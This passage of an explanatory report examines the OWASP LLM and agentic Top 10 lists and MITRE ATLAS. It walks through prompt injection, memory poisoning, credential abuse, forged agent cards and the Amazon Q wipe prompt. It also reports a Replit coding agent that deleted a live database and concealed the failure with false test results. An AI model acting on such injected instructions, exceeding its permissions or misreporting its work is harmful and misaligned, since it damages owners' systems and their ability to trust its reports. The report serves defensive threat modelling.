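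The following example is illustrative, and all the scores in it are invented.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 75 | 71.25 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 80 | 42.5 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 40 | 20 | 35 |

Here prompt injection stays first because its lead in the vote outweighs its low incident score. Misinformation gains 12.5 points from the incidents and overtakes Hidden Context Exposure, which beat it in the vote. The order is sensitive to the weights. If the incidents counted for 30% instead of 25%, disclosure would overtake prompt injection, 71.5 to 69.5. The real scores may not be so close, but OWASP would make the ranking easier to trust by publishing the result under several weights.

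Both sources of evidence have biases. Some contributors to the list, including Palo Alto Networks, sell AI security products, and people tend to worry about the problems they work on. Miessler, who has led an OWASP project, argues that data is no more neutral. He was criticising OWASP lists built on data that companies submit, which he calls highly skewed by each company's business and training. The 2026 incidents came from public databases, which avoids that fault, but someone still has to decide that an event is worth reporting. Giving the incidents a minority weight in the first year seems sensible to me only as a provisional choice, because the 25% figure isn't derived from the data.

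### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of the list, but it would have dropped off if only incidents had counted. Misinformation ended up seventh after ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents, a gap that Invicti describes as the widest on the list.

OWASP thinks practitioners underestimate the risk of misinformation, since a wrong answer now often leads directly to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and files a critical report about a flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The same assistant could do more harm if it had permission to change the live system.

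The mix of databases may explain part of the gap. Vulnerability databases label flaws with CWE entries, none of which matches misinformation, so misinformation incidents probably come mostly from the AI-harm database. If so, misinformation's position depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each source. Voters may also have ranked it low because they were voting on a list of security risks, and misinformation often involves no attacker.

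### Explaining the shortage of recorded injections

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Some such effect must exist, because an attack that a company blocks seldom becomes a public record. It is much less clear that the effect is large enough to push the top risk out of the top ten by count.

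*The Attacker Moves Second* showed that the known defences are not very good. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them.

A better version of OWASP's explanation is that companies fail to stop injections but limit what an injected model can do, so nothing worth reporting happens. This fits OWASP's own advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the many incidents of excessive agency, which suggest that plenty of companies have not limited their models. Any explanation based on defence also has trouble accounting for Sensitive Information Disclosure. Practitioners rank it second and presumably work hard to prevent it, yet its incident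 count is about as high as one would expect from the vote.

OWASP has previously used attention to explain the opposite result. The change log for its 2013 web list quotes a note that login and session flaws had become more prevalent in the data, probably because the area was "being looked at harder". More attention can raise a count by uncovering flaws or lower it by preventing them, so without a separate measure of how well companies defend themselves, OWASP could treat either a high or a low count as support for the vote.

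The databases may also miss many injections. CVE records normally cover products that other people use, so if the shop finds an injection flaw in an assistant it built for itself, it can fix the flaw without telling anyone. The CVE list was also never guaranteed to include every public disclosure, as Jericho (2015) pointed out in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* when a company used it to count SQL injection flaws. But private applications also leak data and have excessive permissions, so missing records alone don't explain why injection ranks so far below those risks.

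The way incidents are labelled could explain that. Suppose 100 incidents all begin with a prompt injection, and 60 end with leaked data and 40 with an agent deleting something. A classifier that labels incidents by outcome would count 60 disclosures, 40 cases of excessive agency and no injections. One that labels them by first cause would count only 100 injections. One that can assign several labels would count 100 injections, 60 disclosures and 40 cases of excessive agency. The GitLab flaw, in which an injection could expose a private issue, could likewise be labelled as an injection, a disclosure or both.

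Vulnerability databases can give one flaw several labels. For example, a 2025 record in CIRCL's database lists a flaw under both the general entry for injection and the specific entry for SQL injection. It is unclear from the published accounts of OWASP's method whether its classifiers could do the same. If they had to choose one category, and usually chose the one that described the outcome, the results would look much like OWASP's, with injection low and disclosure and excessive agency high.

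The voters could also be wrong. Researchers often demonstrate prompt injection, partly because it is easy to demonstrate, and criminals may have found simpler ways to make money. Labelling seems the most likely main cause because it explains the difference between injection and its usual consequences, but this is a guess until OWASP or someone else examines the records.

### The data that would decide

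The easiest test would be to have people relabel a random sample of the 6,639 sorted incidents, recording how each attack began separately from the harm it caused. If many disclosures and agency failures began with injection, labelling would be the explanation. This would also measure the classifiers' error rate. Counting the vulnerability databases and the AI-harm database separately would show how much the ranking of misinformation depends on the mix of databases.

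Testing the defence effect requires data on applications where nothing went wrong. OWASP has experience with such data from its web list. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* explains that automated tools report every instance of a flaw while human testers report one finding with examples, so raw totals are hard to compare. The 2017 project therefore counted how many applications had at least one instance. According to Respan, the 2025 web list draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications.

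For LLM applications, testers could attempt the same set of injections against a large sample of systems and report the share in which at least one attempt caused harm. If OWASP's explanation is right, that share should be low among companies that spend heavily on defence and much higher among the rest. Company logs would also help, since many attempts with few successes would support OWASP's explanation, whereas few attempts would suggest that attackers are not very interested. Logs would miss the injections that nobody detected, so they could not settle the question without the tests.

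The shop doesn't need to wait for this research before testing for injection. Even if few public records name injection as the cause, it can lead to several of the other risks on the list, and a tester who skipped it would miss an obvious route to the customer database.

### Designing for a model that will be fooled

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications mainly advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. NIST and David C recommend the same, but this is a change for OWASP's contributors. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed about as avoidable as SQL injection. He now considers it unavoidable.

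The advice works because permissions can be strict even though models are unpredictable. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, suggests giving an agent a credential that gives access only to the records it needs, expires quickly and can be cancelled. The shop's software could open a connection that reads only the logged-in customer's orders and closes when the chat ends. An attacker who takes full control of the model during that chat still can't read other customers' orders.

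HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition also recommends Willison's "lethal trifecta" check. An agent is in danger if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The shop's assistant would meet all three conditions if it could see orders, read product reviews and send email. Removing any one of them blocks data theft by this route, but not every kind of damage. An assistant that can't send anything out could still obey a planted instruction to cancel orders.

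ReversingLabs reports that the project can support its advice with evidence for the first time. The incidents support the premise that models get fooled and that agents then cause damage. They can't show how well containment works, because that would require comparing companies that restricted their agents with similar companies that did not.

Containment also does little about misinformation. If the assistant invents a returns policy and a customer relies on it, the assistant hasn't exceeded its permissions or misused a tool. For the Misinformation entry, OWASP instead advises basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The Supply Chain entry likewise depends on prevention, such as checking a file's hash before loading it.

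Maccherone accepts the advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps in front of their agents. He argues that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would rather companies detected failures quickly and corrected the cause. Fast detection is valuable, but it comes too late for irreversible actions. The shop could reasonably wait to review the logs after its assistant changes a delivery note, but require a person to approve any large refund first.

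### The model as a component

The 2026 edition covers the model only as a component of an application. Once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems, OWASP directs readers to its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP says neither list is complete without the other.

Excessive Agency is relevant to both OWASP's LLM list and its agentic list, since a model needs some ability to act before it can have too much. OWASP keeps it on the LLM list and cross-references the agentic one. For a shop's AI assistant that looks up one order and replies, the LLM list covers most of what the shop needs to test. If the assistant can also remember customers, negotiate with a courier's agent and issue refunds by itself, the testers need both lists, even if the model and its system prompt have hardly changed.

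## The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

Once the shop's assistant has a refund tool, a memory and a login of its own, a mistake can move money before anyone reads it, whereas a mistake in an answer does no harm until somebody believes it. OWASP had covered part of this risk under Excessive Agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt they had to cover agent security in more depth. OWASP released this second list on 9 December 2025, with 2026 in its title. OWASP has not replaced the list since, and used it to sort the incidents in its round-up for the third quarter of 2026.

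### How OWASP made the list

More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and suppliers contributed to the list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). They revised drafts on GitHub. Kellen Carl, for example, reworked Ken Huang's first draft of the identity entry after comments from Keren Katz, who co-led the list. The public consultation included JPMorgan, Airbus and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

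A board of eleven experts then reviewed the result. They included Vassilev, who worked on the NIST taxonomy, and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute. The board's independence was limited, because six members worked for Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon or Zenity, which all sell AI or security products.

The press release and the launch post describe no vote or incident count like those behind the 2026 LLM list, so it is safer to treat the numbers from 1 to 10 as labels than as a measured order of danger. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks "are not theoretical" and name a case for six of the ten entries, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. The first three of these are among the entries that differ most from the LLM list, so the newest material had the least public evidence at launch.

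### The ten entries

| Entry | Risk | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in a supplier's email turns a request for a summary into an order to send out customer data |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Asked to clear out old orders, the agent deletes current ones with a tool it is allowed to use |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The delivery agent ends up with the refund agent's credentials |
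| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent connects to an impostor's copy of a postage tool |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes a script to tidy a spreadsheet and includes an attacker's command |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | A customer gets a false refund rule into the agent's memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody poses as the courier's agent and reports parcels lost |
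| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One false recall notice leads to thousands of refunds |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A manager approves a fraudulent invoice because the agent says it has checked it |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its job and gives misleading reports about what it did |

In ASI01, the attacker uses prompt injection to redirect an agent's whole plan, not just one answer. ASI02 resembles Excessive Agency, but the agent may be misusing a legitimate tool with legitimate permission. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one.

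ASI04 differs from the LLM list's Supply Chain entry mainly because an agent may pick up tools while it is running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A check made before release won't cover those tools. For ASI05, Sotiropoulos cites a demonstration by the security company Positive Security in which Auto-GPT, an early agent, followed instructions on a web page to download and run a script. The script then broke out of the container meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer.

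### Identity and privilege abuse

Agents use other systems by presenting credentials, often tokens, which are strings of characters that a system accepts as proof of permission. In Sotiropoulos's example, the attacker controls nothing except a request to a minor agent:

1. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing a company's code.
2. It hands part of a job to a coordinating agent, and the token goes along with the rest of the context.
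3. The attacker sends the coordinating agent a crafted request.
4. The agent uses the token to make private code public or delete it, and GitHub complies because the token is valid.

A token tied to one job stops the attack chain at its last step. If the token only allows reading one project and expires when the job ends, a coordinating agent that leaks it or obeys the attacker can't expose other data or delete anything. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer taxonomy of threats to agents, also recommends checking whether the person behind a request has the right to make it. If the software checks only the agent's rights, every user can in effect do whatever the agent can.

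*OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the agent security vendor PointGuard AI, says agents can also store credentials that a later session misuses. The guide adds that an agent without its own identity leaves an "attribution gap". If all the shop's agents share one login, for instance, the logs can't show which one issued a refund.

Some identity attacks bypass the model. OWASP describes an attacker who finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to call the company's systems directly. Prompt filters can't stop this attack because the attacker never sends a prompt. The attacker keeps access until someone cancels or replaces the token.

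### Memory and context poisoning

An ordinary injection lasts as long as the conversation that contains it. Memory poisoning lasts until somebody finds the planted text and removes it.

Suppose a customer falsely tells the shop's agent several times that refunds no longer require the item to be sent back. The agent summarises the chat and saves the claim as shop policy. The next week a different customer asks for a refund, the software retrieves the note, and the agent pays without requiring the item back. The attacker only had to send messages in one conversation. OWASP's taxonomy includes a similar scenario, in which false refund policies spread through memory shared by several agents, and another in which a travel-booking agent is led to record that chartered flights are free.

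OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes MemoryTrap, a more elaborate version of the flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a project from the internet and asked the agent for help. The agent detected that some software packages were missing and suggested installing them, and the developer agreed. Malicious content then reached the agent's permanent memory and its global hooks, which are settings that can affect every interaction. It could influence the agent in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt, where the model had treated them as highly trusted. OWASP calls this the right fix for that path, but asks how many other tools still treat stored text as trusted by default.

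The safeguard has to act when the agent writes to memory or when it uses what it wrote. OWASP recommends validating content before storage, keeping sessions separate, and saving snapshots so the owner can restore a clean state. Validation is the weakest of these if another model does it, since a false refund rule looks much like a true one. Recording where each note came from works better. The shop can let its agent remember what a customer said while the refund program reads the policy from a database that no chat can change.

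Sotiropoulos points out that companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining, so risks once confined to a controlled training process now arise during daily use. An injection that appears to fail may have left an entry in the agent's memory that takes effect days later, so testers need to check again in a new session, preferably as a different user.

### Insecure communication between agents

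Companies that use several agents need a way for the agents to exchange requests and results. One common standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), in which each agent presents a card describing its identity and capabilities. If nobody verifies the cards, an attacker can copy one and pose as that agent.

Suppose the shop's agent coordinates deliveries with a courier's agent. The attacker registers a fake agent with a copy of the courier's card. The shop's agent accepts it and sends it delivery instructions, which the attacker can read, alter or answer. The fake agent reports forty parcels lost, and the shop's agent issues forty refunds, without the attacker having to compromise a model or write a clever prompt.

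PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists the defences. Mutual authentication stops the impostor by making each agent prove its identity to the other. A registry of signed cards makes the copied card useless. Digital signatures reveal whether a message was altered along the way. An attacker could still record a genuine "parcel lost" message and resend it with its valid signature, so each message also needs a nonce, a number that the receiver accepts only once.

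These measures establish who sent a message, but not whether it is true. If an attacker has poisoned the real courier agent's memory, its false report will arrive correctly signed. For critical decisions, OWASP suggests requiring several agents to agree, which helps only if their errors are independent. If three agents each accept a false report 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time when they err independently, but up to 5% when they all consult the same poisoned memory. The shop would do better to check the courier's tracking records, which the agents can't edit.

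### Cascading failures

ASI08 covers faults that grow as they spread from one agent to others. A fault may begin with an injection, a poisoned memory or an invented fact. *Cascading Failures*, a training course from the software security company Snyk, distinguishes the entry by how a fault spreads, not by its origin. A fault may therefore start with an attacker who controls only a single message, or without an attacker.

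In the example from Sotiropoulos's slides, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat the alert as authoritative, so they isolate parts of the network and shut down services, causing an outage at the company. Each of these agents may have responded correctly to the alert it received.

A forged recall notice for a pair of headphones could cause the shop the same trouble. The stock agent withdraws the product, the refund agent repays everyone who bought it, and the messaging agent tells 4,000 customers to throw theirs away. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* describes several such patterns, including a planning agent that invents unsafe steps for another agent to carry out automatically. It also warns that poisoned saved data can keep shaping new plans after the original source is gone, so deleting the notice may not end the incident.

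The chain breaks wherever an agent has to stop and get outside confirmation. Sotiropoulos recommends limiting the rate of actions and putting barriers between groups of agents. If the refund program pauses after 20 refunds for the same reason, the shop loses the price of 20 pairs of headphones instead of 4,000, and a person can check the notice with the manufacturer. But reviewers have limited time, and OWASP warns in its taxonomy that attackers may flood them with requests until they approve without reading. The shop should therefore reserve the pause for large or irreversible actions.

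### Amazon Q and Replit

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their editor. In 2025 an attacker got into its code on GitHub and added a prompt instructing the agent to wipe the user's system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0. OWASP says this affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, although the prompt failed to work as intended. NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP Agentic Applications Top 10 Puts Identity Risk in Focus* says the attacker got in because an automated build system had a token with excessive permissions, and it lists the incident as CVE-2025-8217.

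Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the case under ASI02 because the agent would have used its normal tools to do the damage. OWASP's taxonomy, updated to accompany the list, instead lists it under supply chain attacks. Both labels are defensible, but the supply chain label is more useful to a developer because better control of the build token or a review before release would have stopped the prompt from reaching anybody. The incident is rather weak evidence for ASI02, since the tools did not carry out the instruction.

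In the other case, which had no attacker, a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools, deleted a live database and then concealed the failure. OWASP's accounts of the cause differ. According to the taxonomy, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, it invented a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted the database.

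The launch post uses the incident to support ASI10, Rogue Agents. The concealment fits that entry, as it would make the agent's reports unreliable when the owner needed them. The taxonomy again files the case under supply chain, which is hard to justify because its description mentions no component tampering. The causes it lists are poor separation between test and live systems, tools without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and failure to validate prompts before acting on them. Without access to the live database, the agent could not have deleted it, whatever its reasoning.

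### The longer taxonomy of threats

OWASP built the Top 10 on *Agentic AI*, which it first published in February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats numbered T1 to T17, each with scenarios and safeguards. A team works through six questions about its system:

- Does the agent decide its own steps?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools or other systems?
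- Does it depend on authentication?
- Does it need people in order to work?
- Does it interact with other agents?

Each "yes" leads to a group of threats, so a team with a single agent can skip the last group. The Top 10 doesn't filter threats this way, but it is much quicker to read.

Some threats carry over to the list almost unchanged. For example, Memory Poisoning (T1) became ASI06, and Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (T11) became ASI05. Remote code execution (RCE) means running commands on someone else's computer. Other threats share an entry, such as Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) and Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16), which both fit under ASI07.

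Two threats have no heading of their own in the agentic list. Resource Overload (T4) is mostly covered by Unbounded Consumption in the LLM list. Repudiation and Untraceability (T8), where nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, has no heading in either list. Leaving it to the longer document is a serious omission, because investigators need records of an agent's actions for every other entry. OWASP has since published an Agent Control Standard, announced in September 2026. Under the standard, owners should be able to see what an agent can access, what it did and why.

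Agentic Threat Modeling's *Threat Taxonomy*, a related catalogue, lists T1 to T15 as OWASP's core threats and adds an extended set numbered T16 to T47. Numbers above T15 therefore refer to different threats in different documents, and a tester who cites "T17" should also name the document. OWASP's taxonomy also refers to the LLM list by its 2025 numbers, many of which now belong to other risks.

### Least agency

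Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving a program or person only the access their work requires. The agentic list adds least agency, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

Privilege determines what an agent can reach, while agency also includes how much it decides for itself. Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to £50. Least privilege limits the account it uses to that one action. Applying least agency means also asking whether the agent should decide when to refund, how many refunds to make in a row, and whether to pass the job to another agent. A fixed program may be able to handle the common case, where tracking records show that a parcel is lost. The agent then only has to read the customer's message and identify the order.

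The drawback of least agency is that buyers often want autonomy. An agent that asks permission at every step saves little work, and its reviewers soon stop paying attention. Like limits on permissions, least agency is also harder to apply to a general assistant than to one with a narrow job. It is still a useful default because it requires developers to justify each addition.

### How much of the list is new

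Critics can fairly object that OWASP has renamed familiar problems. An article quoted in Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* says that most of the taxonomy's original fifteen threats already exist in chatbots and other LLM systems. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* classifies eleven of the fifteen as entirely new, but its table places entries from the LLM list beside several of those eleven, such as Excessive Agency beside rogue agents. The two sources differ mainly over how closely a threat must resemble an older one to count as existing. OWASP says only that the threats are "either new or agentic variations of existing threats".

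Identity is the critics' strongest example. Carl's draft of ASI03 described "fundamentally new attack vectors", but Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* calls identity management "the bane of cybersecurity's existence for years". Chris Hughes, who hosts Resilient Cyber, sat on the list's review board. The remedies for ASI07 are also familiar, since engineers used signatures and nonces long before language-model agents existed. Separating test systems from live ones is an even older practice, and it would have saved the database in the Replit case.

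The reply is that agents change who can use a permission. A conventional refund program does only what its code allows, so an attacker has to find a bug in it. An agent chooses its actions partly from the text it reads, so anyone who can supply that text has some chance of controlling how it uses its permissions. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds that agents hold permissions across many systems and act at machine speed.

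Errors also spread further when agents share memory and pass work to one another. A false refund policy in a chatbot's answer misleads one customer, but one stored in shared memory can affect every later refund. Nguyen (2026) argues that most existing frameworks assume predictable control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and hostile inputs that can be identified. None of these assumptions holds for such agents.

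An entry is most useful when it leads a team to a test or safeguard that it would otherwise have missed. ASI07 adds little by this standard, apart from its reminder that a correctly signed message can be false. ASI03 helps where agents pass credentials along with their context, which an ordinary review of accounts might not reveal. ASI06 and ASI08 are much more useful, because a tester who examines one session or one agent at a time can miss failures that appear a week later or only when agents work together. A company that already manages its credentials well can reuse much of that work for ASI03 and ASI07, and spend more of its testing time on memory and cascades.

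## MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free knowledge base that breaks attacks down into the steps an attacker takes and records how good the evidence is that each step works. It helps testers work out how an attacker would bring about the risks in the OWASP lists, which give only a few scenarios for each. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary for planning defences, having found that teams without one often overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

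### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS contains tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies. The first three work as they do in ATT&CK, MITRE's older record of how intruders behave. Mitigations are safeguards. A case study breaks one attack into a sequence of steps and lists the technique used in each step and the tactic it served. MITRE publishes everything in a single machine-readable file, according to its data guide, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data*.

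CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training site, retells an early case. In 2020 Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. In ATLAS terms, the attack went roughly as follows:

1. Under the tactic AI Model Access, the testers sent queries to the model through its API, the interface that other programs use.
2. Under AI Attack Staging, they used the answers to build a working copy of the model. They then searched for inputs that the copy handled wrongly. One of the techniques here is Create Proxy AI Model.
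3. Under Impact, they sent those inputs to the real model, which approved resources it should have refused. The technique is Evade AI Model.

Writing the attack out this way helps a defender see where to intervene. Microsoft could have noticed the unusual number of queries in the first step, or checked the approvals in the third. It had much less chance of noticing the second, because attackers can study a copy on their own computers.

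MITRE took fourteen of the sixteen tactics from ATT&CK, and these apply to ordinary break-ins too. They include Persistence (keeping a foothold) and Exfiltration (getting data out). MITRE added the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Since October 2021, each technique's page has also shown examples from the case studies, so readers can see which attacks used it (MITRE, 2021).

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) treats the links between techniques and mitigations as a mathematical relation. If T is the set of techniques and M the set of mitigations, then the relation is

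R ⊆ T × M

R is a list of pairs, each joining one technique to one mitigation. One pair joins the theft of data through an agent's tools to "Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions", which means a person approves what the agent does. The pairs don't include a number for how much the mitigation helps. The mitigations are also abstract, as *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* points out, so somebody has to decide what evidence would show that a company has put one in place. At the online shop, "human in the loop" could mean a manager who reads every refund request, or an employee who clicks "approve" 300 times a day.

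### Growth since 2021

MITRE and Microsoft began the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021. The first two rows below come from the release notes of MITRE (2021) and from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). For May 2026, the figures for tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data file, as captured in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The figures for sub-techniques and case studies come from CyberDefenders, and the figure for mitigations comes from EC-Council, a certification body.

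| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 36 techniques in the first 51 months and 35 in the next eight. It added 20 case studies in the first period and 24 in the second. Attacks on AI have probably become more common, but the counts don't measure the increase, because MITRE also gained contributors and divided some subjects more finely.

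These counts depend on the release and on whether sub-techniques are included, so a quoted figure needs both details. EC-Council gives 170 techniques where MITRE's file has 101, evidently because it also counts sub-techniques. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) still gives 14 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, while a reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* on the AI Era website gives the same count for the February 2026 release. That page warns that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI and tells readers to check with MITRE. It also attaches the wrong number to one of the case studies discussed below.

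### Maturity levels

In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field, which records the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

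A laboratory experiment on a model that nobody uses would therefore support "feasible". Microsoft's exercise supports "demonstrated", since the model was in use but the attackers worked for its owner. The case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, supports "realized". In 2016 users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

Many of the systems in the ATLAS case studies are real, but ATLAS labels some of the cases as exercises. CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is therefore only partly right, and a reader who wants to know what criminals do has to separate the exercises from the incidents.

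The ATLAS website lets users filter techniques by maturity. If the shop's testers have a week, they can first remove any technique that needs a part their system lacks, such as memory poisoning if the assistant has no memory. They can then start with the realized techniques and work down. But they also need to consider the harm. A table that MITRE published in February 2026 lists stealing data through an agent's tools as realized and destroying data through them as only demonstrated. If the shop's agent can delete orders but can't send anything out, the testers should begin with data destruction.

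Maturity is a rough guide to likelihood at best. A single incident is enough to make a technique realized, and the definitions set no expiry date for evidence. A technique that one gang used once in 2022 can have the same level as one that criminals use every day. The level also describes the technique in general, so the shop can't use it to judge whether its own assistant would resist.

### Techniques for attacking agents

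Most of the recent growth concerns agents. MITRE's September 2025 release added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents, which it developed with Zenity. It also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Zenity describes five more techniques in the first release of 2026. These are some of the additions:

| Technique | Added | Example from the shop |
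|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | September 2025 | A customer plants a false refund rule in the agent's memory or in the current conversation |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 | A customer gets the agent to describe its tools and what triggers them |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 | An attacker switches off the setting that requires approval for large refunds |
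| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 | An intruder finds the courier's password in the agent's settings file |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | September 2025 | A customer's question makes the search step fetch a staff document containing a password |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Early 2026 | The agent uses its file tool to find passwords on a shared drive |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Early 2026 | An attacker leaves a false price list where the agent will open it |
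| AI Agent Clickbait | Early 2026 | A fake "next step" button gets the shop's browsing agent to download a file |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Early 2026 | The agent deletes the order history |

Three of these are ways to steal a password, but the password is in a different place each time. Depending on the technique, the shop would need to protect the settings file, clean up the searchable documents or restrict the file tool. Unlike NIST's broad entry for data extraction, a report that names the exact technique shows the developer where to look.

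ATLAS had already covered attacks on retrieval in some detail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* highlights four techniques from spring 2025, including Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, Retrieval Content Crafting and RAG Poisoning. An attacker could use these three in order against the shop, first finding out which documents the assistant searches, then writing a passage that matches customers' questions about refunds, and finally getting it into the collection.

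### Companies that contribute

Anyone can submit a case study through the ATLAS website, which checks the uploaded file against a schema for missing fields and other format errors. This check can't detect false claims. MITRE also runs a database for sharing AI incidents. Companies that want to be more involved can join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which started its Secure AI project in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The project also built new submission tools and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

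Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen companies. At least four, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, mainly sell security. Five are banks, and the rest include Microsoft, Siemens and a hospital group. Users of AI systems therefore have some influence on the project, although Zenity, which worked on many of the agent techniques, is a security vendor.

Vendors are well placed to do this work because they examine many customers' systems and employ people who look for new attacks full time. Others can check vendors' entries when they rest on public evidence. For example, Zenity says its contribution on SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service, drew on publicly documented research.

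Vendors could divide up the subject to suit their products, which is a greater risk than that they will invent attacks. Zenity tells security chiefs that alignment with a framework is becoming a "procurement signal", meaning buyers use it to choose suppliers. It also suggests that companies measure their progress by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they monitor. Suppose a product detects one technique out of ten, or 10%. If MITRE splits that technique into three and the product detects all three, its coverage rises to three out of twelve, or 25%, though the product hasn't changed.

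AI Agent Clickbait shows how hard it can be to judge whether a technique needs its own entry. In Zenity's hypothetical example, a browsing agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page's metadata. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, though Zenity calls AI Agent Clickbait a class of attack that "does not exist in traditional cybersecurity models". A separate entry is more justified when the lure is a button or a picture, because a tester who tries only hidden text would miss those. MITRE could make such decisions easier to assess by naming each technique's contributor and explaining why the technique needs a separate entry.

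MITRE's own researchers have noticed another weakness of coverage percentages. Their study of 144 detection rules for Windows found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not by itself show how deep or how good the detection is. The same caution should apply to ATLAS. The study appears on the same blog as *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), which announced the investigation described next.

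### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, handle files and send messages without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", which they download from a public registry. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, researchers reported four ways of attacking it. MITRE (2026) published its investigation on 9 February.

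MITRE turned each attack into a case study. The table matches its summaries to ATLAS techniques, and simplifies the sequences.

| Case study | Attack | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
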